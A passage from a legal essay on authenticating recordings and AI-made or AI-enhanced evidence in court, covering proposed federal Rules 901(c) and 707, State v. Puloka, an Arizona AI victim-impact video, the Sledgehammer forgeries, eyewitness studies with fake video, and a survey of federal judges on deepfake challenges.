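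Much of a recording's useful history is easy to provide. A court could ask the offering party to state under oath who made the recording, or how it arrived, and to produce the original file if there is one. The other side could inspect the device when it had a serious reason to. A party who had lost the device or never had it could explain why, much as India's supreme court excused a candidate who could not get a certificate from election officials. The woman in *Amyda* could have met these requirements by explaining how she received the video. The requirements would not stop a forger who lies well under oath, but they would give his opponent a specific account to check and the access to evidence that draft Rule 901(c) leaves out. They seem better than New York's rule, which can exclude a recording despite strong evidence that it is genuine.

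Under a rule as strict as New York's, the sister's recognition of the voice would not authenticate the voicemail. The man would need a witness who could establish that the message was genuine and unaltered. If he had lost the phone and could find no such witness, the judge would exclude the message even if his former wife had really left it.

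## Evidence openly made or enhanced with AI

The man in the voicemail dispute says the message is real, and his former wife says he is hiding where it came from. Suppose he also offers a report from an AI voice-comparison program that puts the match between the caller and his former wife at 97%. He says openly that a program produced the report. To authenticate it, he only has to show that it is the program's true output. The program could still be wrong, perhaps because its makers trained it on clear speech and it does badly with telephone calls.

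Furman's May 2026 report to the Standing Committee treats "acknowledged" AI as a separate problem from deepfakes. Its example is a program that assesses how similar two works of art are. The committee worries that such a program might be unreliable in ways the other side can't easily find. The hearsay rule is unlikely to help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

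Judges already have a suitable test when an expert witness relies on such a program. Under Rule 702, the offering party must show that the expert's opinion will probably help the factfinder, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Rule 702 less clearly applies if the party instead calls a technician who pressed the button but doesn't know how the program works, or only attaches a certificate. The main obstacle to admitting the report might then be the low standard for authentication.

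### *State v. Puloka*

In Washington state, prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders over a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed it on a phone, and the unaltered ten-second video was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. Puloka said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a second version, which a film-maker had made clearer with AI, and they were open about how he had made it.

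CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* summarises what the experts told the judge. The film-maker, Brian Racherbaeumer, had used a commercial program from Topaz Labs to sharpen fuzzy images and smooth their blocky edges. He acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He did not know what videos the developers had trained the program on, or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its methods were opaque and proprietary.

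Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst called by the prosecution, said that Topaz had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original frames contained and had changed the shapes and colours of objects. The program had also removed flaws that analysts use to work out how the phone compressed each frame. Phones save space by storing some frames whole and others only as changes from neighbouring frames, so an analyst needs to know which kind a frame is before relying on a small detail in it.

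Judge Leroy McCullogh excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. He applied the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which Washington courts still use for new scientific techniques. Under that test, the party offering the evidence must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that Topaz's popularity with film-makers did not help Puloka, because McCullogh considered forensic video analysts the relevant community and they had not accepted Topaz. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports that he also feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about a process that nobody could review.

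The ruling did fairly little harm to the defence, since the jury could still watch the original and a second defence expert could base his testimony on it. As a trial judge's decision, it does not bind other courts. The *Frye* test depends on what specialists accept, so McCullogh did not have to decide whether the enhanced version misrepresented the shooting. If analysts come to accept a program like Topaz, courts applying the same test could admit its output.

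### Clarifying detail and generating it

Fredericks did not object to enlarging video, which analysts have done for decades with methods that calculate each new pixel from the recorded ones by a known formula. The simplest, called nearest neighbour, copies the closest recorded pixel. Another, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four closest. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same frame gets the same picture, which contains only information from that frame. In *Swinton*, the Lucis program likewise brought out differences that the camera had recorded but people could not see.

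A program trained on other videos can add detail that the camera did not record. As a simplified example, suppose that one grey pixel in a blurred frame covers an area that a better camera would have recorded as sixteen pixels, eight black and eight white. There are 12,870 ways to arrange them, and every one produces the same grey. Nearest neighbour would fill the area with sixteen grey pixels, which looks poor but does not invent any detail. A trained program could instead choose the arrangement most like the sharp images it was trained on. It might often be right, but its choice would be based partly on scenes unrelated to the case.

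That matters most when the case depends on a detail only a few pixels wide, such as whether a dark shape in someone's hand is a gun or a phone. Jurors who see the original are rightly unsure, but the enhanced version may show them a gun with crisp edges and no sign that the added detail is a guess.

Clarifying and generating overlap somewhat. Averaging also creates pixel values that the camera never recorded, and many phones now process pictures with trained models before saving them, so even an original may contain some generated detail. A court could ask whether the disputed detail depends on anything outside the recording and, if so, how often the program gets such details wrong. Researchers could measure that by blurring thousands of pictures of known objects and running the program on them. A program that passed might be useful, but an expert who reported its conclusion and error rate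 would mislead jurors less than a picture that looked like an ordinary recording.

Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* says that most AI enhancement tools sold to consumers have never been validated for forensic use. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police may also enhance a video with AI to generate a lead and never tell the defence. A rule about admitting evidence would not apply, because the prosecution would not offer the enhanced video at trial.

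### Proposed Rule 707

The federal evidence committee has proposed a new Rule 707 to address evidence openly made with AI. The version published in August 2025 applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would have governed the same conclusion from a witness. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments". The committee had approved this text for comment by eight votes to one, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

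If the rule had been in force, the man with the voice-matching report would have had to show that the program was probably reliable for telephone calls like this one. A certificate that the printout came from the program would not have been enough.

The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

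Criminal defence lawyers made the best case that courts need a rule. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee in May that her colleagues were already seeing this evidence. She distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, a tool police use to examine phones. She said an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but using AI to find patterns or infer relationships in those contents is expert work. The law professor Andrea Roth added that a judge could now admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without scrutiny under Rule 702. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

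Elizabeth Shapiro said the Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. The department believed that the problem had not yet come up in court, and that judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also warned that many technologies commonly used in court combine AI with other methods, so lawyers would argue about which ones the rule covered.

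A New York case suggests that the problem has already arisen. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, allegedly decrypted and organised with AI. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that the judge refused to admit them categorically, because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. The judge managed without a new rule, as the department could point out, but did so by treating reliability as part of authentication, which Capra has said was arguably a mistake. A judge who separated the two questions might have applied only the low standard for authentication and admitted the spreadsheets.

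Some opponents thought the rule would admit too much. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Because the published rule sets requirements for AI output when no expert testifies, parties could read it as an invitation to offer that output without an expert. Others complained that the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, said it covered everything from household appliances to mobile phones.

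### The May 2026 redraft

Capra gave the committee three options for handling output offered without an expert. One required an expert to persuade the judge that the output was reliable. Another required an expert at trial as well, which would have made the new rule almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires the offering party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances".

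The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires reasonable notice. It does not apply to facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

Under the drafters' note, judges should consider whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the other side could access it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless the party offering it has an expert describe the training and show, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate. This exception seems right, since a well-tested program that nobody fully understands may be more accurate than a method that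 an expert can explain but has never tested.

The redraft addresses most of the Washington Legal Foundation's objection, but once an expert has satisfied the judge before trial, the offering party can still show jurors the output without calling that expert. The other side can challenge the output with reports or its own expert, but has nobody to cross-examine. The note suggests that judges warn jurors that AI output can be wrong.

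The redraft also might not cover a video like Puloka's. Its definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, refers to systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A face-matching program clearly fits that definition. A program that fills in missing pixels arguably makes predictions too, but a party could insist that it only sharpened a picture.

The committee agreed that the redraft had changed enough to need a second round of public comment. Before publishing it, members unanimously chose to discuss it at the October 2026 meeting, alongside draft Rule 901(c). The redraft could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, if officials do not shelve the AI rules.

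### Whether to abolish Rule 901(b)(9)

Edward Imwinkelried argues that Rule 901(b)(9) should be repealed because a test of accuracy does not belong among the authentication rules. He calls the provision "an apple among oranges" because the other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to authenticate a particular item, whereas this one is a way to validate a system that can produce many.

Repealing the rule would apparently make little difference to lawyers, although the evidence comes from a small sample. The Texas Law Review essay found nineteen opinions, twelve civil and seven criminal, by searching two legal databases for the rule's number. Almost all involved fairly complex electronics such as phones, computers and GPS devices, not the simple machines Capra had in mind. In seventeen of the cases, the party offering the evidence had not relied on the rule, and in ten of those the court still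 found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Thirteen opinions mentioned an obvious substitute for the rule, the testimony of a witness who knows what the item is.

The essay nevertheless recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now, because of the change to Rule 707. The August 2025 wording of Rule 707 would apparently have covered the evidence in all nineteen cases. The redraft covers only AI, which featured in just one, *Gogic*. In another, a witness had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail without knowing how the device worked. If the committee repealed Rule 901(b)(9) and adopted the redraft, a court might admit such data without anyone checking its accuracy. It would be better to move the accuracy test out of the authentication rules, but the committee has not drafted a replacement.

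### The victim's video in Arizona

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in November 2021. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. At Horcasitas's sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke to the court. The Copper Courier reports that she wrote the script herself, after struggling to decide what to say.

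According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure in the video began by explaining that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. It then called the video a true representation of who Pelkey was and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also included genuine footage of Pelkey.

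Judge Todd Lang said he loved the AI and felt "that was genuine", according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He thought the forgiveness matched the character others had described that day. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had asked for.

Lang could watch the video because most rules of evidence do not apply at a sentencing hearing, where guilt is already settled and the judge is choosing a punishment. A victim's relatives can usually describe their loss there without taking an oath or facing cross-examination. The family's lawyer told The Copper Courier that Arizona lets relatives do so in any digital format. At a trial, a judge would almost certainly have excluded the video, since Pelkey never said the words and his supposed forgiveness had no bearing on whether Horcasitas was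 guilty.

On appeal, the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from any other video shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Their argument resembles the nineteenth-century theory that a photograph is a witness's own description in another form. Under that theory, Wales was giving her opinion of what her brother would have said, and the likeness illustrated it.

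The Arizona Court of Appeals rejected the argument on 30 September 2026. It upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing, because Lang had relied on an unreliable video. Although the rules are looser at sentencing, he still had to consider whether the information was reliable.

The video was authentic in that it was exactly what Wales said it was. But it was weak evidence of Pelkey's own wishes, because it added only his face and voice to his sister's opinion. Lang knew that a computer had generated the video and still spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". Jurors who hear a warning about AI output under Rule 707 may find that warning just as hard to keep in mind.

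## Whether earlier adjustments kept fact-finding accurate

People who want to keep the present rules often argue that courts will cope with AI because they coped with photographs, tape and computer files. Cheng's essay relies partly on this history. Mnookin showed how judges fitted photographs into existing rules, but juries can go on reaching wrong verdicts even when a medium fits the rules.

A court can err by relying on a forged recording or by excluding a genuine one. It could avoid the first mistake entirely by admitting nothing, or the second by admitting everything, so anyone who says that courts coped needs to count both. Nobody seems to have done so for any period before generative AI.

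### Forgeries that came to light

None of the leading American cases on photographs and tape, from *Cowley* to *Biggins*, is known for a recording that later proved to be forged. The clearest example of forged evidence swaying a verdict is a Turkish case in which the forgeries were computer files.

In January 2010 the newspaper Taraf published what it said were army plans from 2003 for a coup, code-named Sledgehammer. The plans, which an informant had supplied on CDs, included bombing a mosque and shooting down a Turkish jet. In September 2012 an Istanbul court sentenced 236 officers to prison, and an appeal court upheld the judgment a year later.

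The economist Rodrik (2014), in *The Plot Against the Generals*, describes how he and his wife, the daughter of lead defendant General Çetin Doğan, investigated the files. Using a search engine from an office in America, she found dozens of anachronisms. One file, supposedly last saved in 2003, listed a drug company under a name it adopted only after an Italian firm bought it in 2008. A defence lawyer told Reuters that other files used a typeface that did not reach Microsoft Windows until 2007, according to Ahram Online's *Turkish court acquits remaining military officers over alleged coup plot*. The forgers had apparently set back a computer's clock. They had also bundled the forged CDs with genuine military ones, which made the set look more credible.

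Rodrik is hardly neutral, but anyone can check when a company changed its name. Turkey's constitutional court found in June 2014 that the trial had been unfair, and a new court acquitted all 236 officers in March 2015, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. The new court called the digital evidence "definitely fabricated" (Daily Sabah's *Evidence Gülenist figure Baransu presented in coup plot case ‘definitely fabricated’* (2015)). By then the government had fallen out with the religious movement it blamed for the forgeries, so acquittals were politically easier. An appeal court later overturned seven of the acquittals, including Doğan's, because it said the defendants had discussed a coup in voice recordings, Turkish Minute reports. The files could be fake even if some defendants were guilty.

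The first court could have found much of this itself. Rodrik says the judges repeatedly refused to appoint experts to examine the files for tampering, and another defendant's lawyer told Al-Monitor (2014) that the judges would not consider the reports the defence had obtained. A stricter authentication rule would have helped only if those judges had been willing to apply it.

Rodrik also describes a related case against an educational foundation. A forensic examiner in Boston found that, after the foundation last used one of its hard drives, somebody had connected the drive to a computer set to the wrong date, copied incriminating files onto it and then erased them. The police could then "recover" the deleted files. A hash value computed after the files were planted would still have matched at trial.

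Whether evidence was planted in India's Bhima Koregaon case is still disputed. An American forensic firm reported that a hacker had planted ten incriminating letters on the laptop of Rona Wilson, an activist accused in the case. India's investigating agency rejects the finding, according to ThePrint's *Bhima Koregaon suspect’s laptop was hacked to plant evidence, US firm claims*. The Wire reports that a second examiner found malware on a drive that police had seized from Wilson. The firm was not reviewing a verdict, so this cannot yet be counted as a case decided by a forgery.

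### Genuine recordings kept out

The opposite mistake, excluding a genuine recording, is easier to trace because a judge who excludes a recording usually explains why. India's supreme court disregarded telephone records that were very probably accurate, and New York's highest court rejected the videos in *M.S.* despite strong signs that they were real. But published opinions include only the exclusions that somebody appealed. They also omit recordings that were never offered in court, such as a tenant's video that her lawyer told her not to bother offering.

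In a Bronx case, a police officer testified that he had found a pistol in a laundry bag in a woman's doorway. Video from a hallway camera showed no bag. When her lawyer sought to play the video in court, prosecutors dropped the case. Without it, according to *‘Testilying’ by Police*, the officer's testimony might have sent her to prison. If a court had refused to admit the video because nobody could describe the camera system, it would have lost the evidence that the officer's story was false.

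### Why a short list proves little

A forgery that fools everyone looks the same as a genuine recording in court records, so the number of known forgeries doesn't show how many there were. Ten known forgeries would mean twenty in total if half are detected, but ten thousand if only one in a thousand is. The Sledgehammer forgers were caught because they used a typeface and a company name that were too new for the documents' supposed date, and more careful forgers might never have been detected.

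Lawyers once assumed that false confessions were rare because few had been proven. Wigmore wrote in 1923 that they were "scarcely conceivable" and that nobody had trustworthy figures for authenticated cases. Garrett's *Substance of False Confessions* (2010) reports that DNA testing had by then cleared 252 convicted people, 42 of whom had falsely confessed to rapes and murders. People had presumably been confessing falsely all along, but before DNA testing they seldom had an independent way to prove it. No comparable test exists to show how often courts were wrong about old photographs and tapes.

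### Testing the witness who vouches

Since the record of verdicts provides so little evidence of accuracy, it makes sense to test the safeguards directly. The main safeguard is a witness who knows the scene and swears that the recording is accurate. This testimony is useful only if the witness's memory is independent of the recording.

In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, Wade, Green and Nash (2010) tested whether a fake video could change what people were willing to say they had seen. They filmed 60 people, each sitting beside a member of the research team who posed as another subject. Both answered quiz questions and bet fake money, taking winnings from a shared bank after a correct answer and returning money after a wrong one. The researchers then doctored the film so that the team member appeared to keep money owed to the bank.

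The researchers told a third of the subjects only that their neighbour was suspected of cheating, told another third that a camera had caught it, and showed the rest the fake video. They asked everyone to sign a witness statement, but only if they had seen the cheating themselves, and warned them that the statement could lead to disciplinary action. Nobody had cheated, but according to the University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, nearly 40% of those who watched the fake video signed at once, and another 10% signed when asked again. The university reports that 10% of those who had only heard about the footage signed, as did about 5% of the control group, who had been told only of the suspicion.

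Those two lower figures probably cover only the first request. A follow-up study, *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations* (Wright, Nash and Wade, 2015), reports an overall rate of 28% for the 2010 experiment, or about 17 people. If about ten of them had watched the fake, then about seven of the forty people who had not watched it must have signed. That fits the abstract of the 2010 paper, in which people who saw the video were three times as likely to sign as the others.

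We can use these numbers to estimate how strongly a signature would support the claim that the neighbour cheated. Suppose the chance that he or she cheated is 50% before anyone signs, and that everyone who saw cheating would sign. If 7 in 40 people who saw no cheating would also sign, a signature raises the chance to about 85%. If half of the people who saw no cheating would sign after watching a fake, a signature raises it only to about 67%.

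In the follow-up, 38 of 72 subjects signed. Showing them the fake roughly tripled the odds of signing, and so did a few minutes of friendly conversation with the experimenter beforehand. Seven of the 38 later gave another member of the team invented details, such as having seen the neighbour "scooping up a lot of money" out of the corner of their eye. The others may have signed to be helpful without believing what they signed.

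The subjects were mostly students, the accusation was minor, and nobody cross-examined them. The researchers also asked them to confirm that an event happened, whereas an authenticating witness confirms that a recording is accurate. Still, lawyers routinely show witnesses a video before the trial. After watching it several times, a witness may sincerely say that it matches her memory, when the video has become part of that memory. Courts could reduce this risk with little effort by having witnesses write down what they remember before they see the recording.

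### Would the person in the fake object?

Courts also expect the person harmed by a forgery to challenge it. Nash and Wade (2008) tested this expectation in *Innocent But Proven Guilty* with the same kind of gambling task, but accused the subjects themselves. They took a clip of each subject correctly collecting winnings and replaced the green tick on the computer screen with a red cross, so that the subject seemed to be stealing from the bank. They showed the clip to half the subjects and told the others only that it existed.

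The experimenter asked each of them to sign a confession, which would cost them their £6 fee. Refusing meant a meeting with the professor in charge. In the first experiment all 30 signed, and in the second, which accused people of taking money three times, 28 of 30 did. To find out who believed the accusation, the researchers recorded each subject talking to a supposed fellow subject in a waiting room:

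| Accusation | What the subject was given | Fully believed it | Thought it might be true | Did not believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took money once | Saw the fake video | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Took money once | Was told of a video | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Took money three times | Saw the fake video | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Took money three times | Was told of a video | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The video made the most difference when the accusation was hard to believe. One subject had no memory of taking the money but said, "I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." Each group had only 15 people. No group was accused without any mention of video, so we can't tell how many would have confessed anyway. It is also much easier to believe that you forgot which pile of toy money to use than that you committed a robbery.

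The results nevertheless support the New York court's refusal to treat Karen Ely's concession about her own voice as proof that nobody had altered the tapes, since people are not always reliable judges of recordings of themselves. The results also suggest that a forgery could affect a case without reaching a jury. If a suspect confesses after seeing a fake, prosecutors may never need to play it in court. Kassin et al. (2025), in a review of research on false confessions, conclude that a confession corrupts other evidence and makes innocent people more likely to plead guilty.

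### Genuine recordings that listeners misheard

An unaltered recording can also mislead a court. Police often record suspects secretly, and the sound can be so poor that jurors need a transcript. Australian courts let detectives supply one, on the theory that repeated listening has made them experts of a kind. The judge then tells jurors to rely on what they hear and use the transcript only as an aid.

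The linguist Helen Fraser tested whether people can do that in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there* (2018). She played 76 people a minute of a recording from a murder trial and asked them to write down what they heard. Almost all wrote the word "money" in one passage, but otherwise their versions differed widely. She then asked 37 of them to find the phrase "Adelaide bank account", which she had made up because it vaguely fitted some of the sounds. Only one of the 76 had written that phrase before she suggested it. Afterwards, 25 of the 37 said they definitely heard it, and the other 12 thought they did.

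She gave the other 39 a phrase from the police transcript, "at the start we made a pact". Nobody had heard anything like it unprompted, but 11 now found it in the right place. Jurors at the real trial in 2008 had that transcript and also knew what the defendant was accused of. They convicted him of murder, and he received a 30-year sentence. Phonetic analysis later showed that the transcript was wrong, according to Fraser's *The Eastman transcripts* (2024). An application to review the conviction still failed because the trial judge had followed the standard safeguards.

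A second suggestion changed listeners' minds just as easily as the first. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) tested this with David Bain's 1994 call to the New Zealand emergency services, in which he reported finding his family dead. A court convicted him of the murders, but he won a retrial on appeal. While digitising the call for the retrial, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. None of the 50 students in the study heard this at first, but about half accepted it once the researchers suggested it. Of those who were given this suggestion first and accepted it, all but one changed their minds when the researchers then suggested "I can't breathe".

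Phonetics experts for both sides in Bain's case agreed that the officer had misheard. The court had the four seconds cut from the recording, and the jury acquitted Bain. The recording was genuine, but cutting part of it was probably the right decision, because what matters is how often jurors come to believe something false, and excluding real sound sometimes makes that less likely.

Police investigating the murder of Colin Winchester, a senior officer, bugged David Eastman's bedroom. Their transcripts of his whispers to himself included "I killed Winchester". At his 1995 trial, experts on both sides found serious faults in the transcripts. The judge checked them against the tapes himself and let the jury use them. A court quashed the conviction in 2014, mainly because of flawed gunshot evidence. The prosecution's expert prepared new transcripts for the 2018 retrial, and they contained few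 of the incriminating words. The jury acquitted Eastman, who received more than $7 million in compensation for 19 years in prison. Fraser was the defence's expert at the retrial, so she is not a neutral source, but the prosecution also abandoned the police transcripts.

Authentication would not have prevented either Australian mistake, since both recordings were what the police said they were. Fraser wants courts to require a reliable transcript from someone independent of the investigation. That seems a better safeguard than relying on a judge to listen, because a transcript has usually already influenced what the judge hears. A forger could exploit the same weakness by captioning a noisy clip so that listeners think they hear the words in the caption.

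### Photographs that prove nothing

Pictures can have a similar effect. Nineteenth-century judges admitted photographs as illustrations of testimony, and judges still tell jurors that some images are only illustrative. In The Jury Expert, the psychologist Eryn Newman and the law professor Neal Feigenson review research suggesting that this warning may not work. In one experiment, people read claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches." They were more likely to believe a claim when it appeared beside a related photograph, such as one of a bowl of macadamia nuts, even though that photograph gave no information about peaches. A later study found that the effect lasted up to two days and that many of the people influenced by the photographs denied it.

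Nobody had tested how such pictures affect legal judgments when Newman and Feigenson wrote. Jason Barnes, a trial consultant who replied to them, agreed that the effect was real but pointed out that laboratory subjects don't hear an opposing lawyer. If a lawyer illustrates an alleged telephone agreement with a stock picture of a handshake, the other side can ask whose hands they are. Barnes thought a portrait of the defendant beside a ticked list of terms would be much harder to attack, and said he would use a graphic like that.

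### Four explanations for past success

If courts did make few mistakes about recordings, effective rules are one of several possible reasons, and the one lawyers tend to prefer. The rules varied a great deal. New York demanded clear and convincing proof for tapes, Michigan accepted a neighbour's recognition of two voices, and federal courts turned the *McKeever* requirements into loose guidance. If the strict requirements had been keeping out forgeries, relaxing them should have let more through, but no wave of exposed forgeries followed. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, since lenient courts might also have exposed fewer of the forgeries they admitted.

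A better explanation is that recordings were hard to forge, as the tape of Ulysses Biggins would have been. This would explain why strict and lenient courts seem to have done about equally well. It also fits the Turkish cases, in which the forged items were mostly documents that anyone could type on a word processor and backdate in seconds by changing the computer's clock.

The threat of prosecution for perjury must also deter some forgers, because someone who forges a tape usually has to lie about it under oath or persuade somebody else to. The threat is often weak, however. BuzzFeed News' *How Video Finally Proved That Cops Lie* describes how video contradicted a police officer's report, sworn declaration and testimony. Eight months after prosecutors dropped the case, he was still on the force and nobody had charged him with perjury. Private litigants may be more afraid of prosecution than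 police officers are. But the threat has no effect on a sincere witness who has been fooled, or on an anonymous informant who leaves a suitcase of CDs with a journalist and never testifies.

Finally, courts may have been lucky, because forgers made careless mistakes or their fakes concerned points that other evidence happened to settle. There may also be no success to explain, because courts made many mistakes that nobody noticed.

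AI makes recordings easy to forge, so courts lose most of the protection they had when forgery was difficult. The threat of a perjury charge is also a weaker deterrent when a forger can deceive an honest witness, like the sister who recognises a cloned voice, although the man who offers the voicemail would still have to lie. Courts are less likely to catch a forgery by luck, because the forger can ask an AI model to look for anachronisms first. Rules that rely on recognising a face or voice lose a good deal of their value, while those that require a custody history or an original file keep much of it.

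The number of errors depends on how many fakes parties offer as well as on the share that courts accept. If one recording in 10,000 used to be forged and courts accepted half the forgeries, they would have relied on five fakes in every 100,000 recordings. If one in 100 is now forged and courts are no better at catching them, they will rely on 500. Courts could therefore have made few errors for a long time even if their rules caught very few forgeries. This is the main weakness in the argument that courts coped before, even if their record is as good as their defenders believe.

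### Evidence that would decide between them

An audit of old cases could separate these explanations. Researchers would draw a random sample of the recordings that parties offered in some period before generative AI, including those that judges excluded, and have examiners look for forgeries:

- If there were few forgeries in the whole sample, then difficulty or fear of perjury had stopped most people before they got to court.
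- If there were many among the excluded recordings but few among the admitted ones, the rules had worked.
- If there were many among the admitted recordings, the rules had failed, and only the juries could have prevented wrong verdicts.

The same audit would show how many genuine recordings judges had excluded. To learn whether difficulty or fear of perjury did more to deter forgery, researchers could compare tapes with text messages. People have been able to fake a screenshot of a text message for years without AI, and lying about one under oath carries the same penalty as lying about a tape. If fake messages were far more common than fake tapes, difficulty probably mattered more.

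Such an audit would be hard to do. The experts who examined Nixon's tape needed the original and the machine, and courts often destroy exhibits, as the family court did in *M.S.* A forgery good enough to fool the trial court might also fool the auditors. Mock trials avoid this last problem because the researchers make the forgeries themselves. They could show some jurors a genuine recording and others a fake, vary the foundation that the judge requires, and count both kinds of error under each rule.

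## How often fakes, and false claims of fakery, reach court

Nobody has audited present-day cases that way either, so the best available figures come from asking judges what they remember. When the federal evidence committee debated deepfakes in November 2025, several judges wanted to know how often deepfakes came up in court before proposing a rule, according to Bloomberg Government. The committee then asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to run a survey.

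### The survey of federal judges

In January 2026 the center asked every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and the judges of two specialist courts, whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. It received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Fifteen judges had seen such a challenge, 914 had not, and two skipped the question. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the results, dated 25 March, in the papers for its May meeting.

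Ten of the fifteen reported one challenge over 2024 and 2025, one reported two, and four reported three or four. Together they reported 24 to 28 challenges, mostly in civil cases.

The center's researchers could trace only four of the cases. In one, the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late, so the judge's order gives little guidance on how to decide such a dispute. In another, the lawyers argued about whether one side could show a zoomed-in clip of a video already in evidence, which is not what most people mean by a deepfake. The docket of a third showed no dispute about evidence. The fourth, *United States v. Hernandez*, was far more serious. The first two cases date from 2023 and 2022, so some judges evidently counted older disputes too.

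The fifteen judges reported deepfake challenges, and would have answered yes whether the challenging party had exposed a forgery or lied about a genuine recording. Fakes that nobody questioned would not appear in the survey. The center also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes, and did not ask about forged text messages or documents. Judges who had seen a deepfake challenge may have been more likely to reply, in which case 1.6% would be too high for federal judges as a whole.

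The center also asked whether judges would require an initial showing from the challenging party before looking into a claim of fakery. Among those who had never met one, 745 of 905 (82%) said they would, and 679 of them described what they would want. About 42% of the descriptions asked for some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% asked only for a good argument. Just 3% asked for an expert. Many judges would thus be easier to satisfy than draft Rule 901(c), which demands evidence. Judges with some experience of the problem were more evenly divided: eight had required an initial showing and nine had not. (Those seventeen include the two who skipped the first question.)

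Of the judges who had not encountered a challenge, 487 of 889 (55%) wanted the rules on authenticity amended to deal with deepfakes, compared with five of the fifteen who had. Riana Pfefferkorn, who thinks the present rules are adequate, pointed to those five in a talk summarised in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026). Experience may well make judges less worried about deepfakes, but fifteen is a small group. Even if 55% of all experienced judges wanted an amendment, a random sample of fifteen would include five or fewer supporters about 8% of the time.

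### An indictment in Texas

In *Hernandez*, an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details emerged in open court only at the sentencing hearing on 21 January 2026, while the survey was under way.

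Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The center's researchers describe the evidence only as false, and Brinsa found nothing in the public record suggesting that a forensic examination had exposed it. The docket of the dismissed case contains no ruling on authenticity, so anyone searching court opinions for forged recordings would have missed the case.

A stricter Rule 901 would not have prevented the indictment, because the ordinary rules of evidence do not bind grand juries. It might have helped at a trial, but by then the innocent person would have spent months under a federal charge. Prosecutors and police are better placed than judges to catch this kind of forgery, since they can ask an informant for the original device before charging anyone.

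### *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

The best-documented deepfake in an American court was poorly made. In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones asked a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, to decide their lawsuit in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included two videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Kolakowski became suspicious because the woman's face showed no expression and the picture looped. The woman's mouth also did not match her words. Another exhibit appeared to show the real Haas, who had a different accent and different gestures.

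At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. Kolakowski then ordered the couple to answer questions under oath. According to Berman, Maridol Mendones replied that the videos did involve AI but blamed Haas for supplying them. The judge did not believe her. One file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device, and Kolakowski pointed out that Apple's own AI features need a much newer phone. That point is weak by itself, since the owner of an old phone can use another company's AI program. But the metadata also contained a copyright claim, which is unusual, and the judge suspected that somebody had added to the metadata later.

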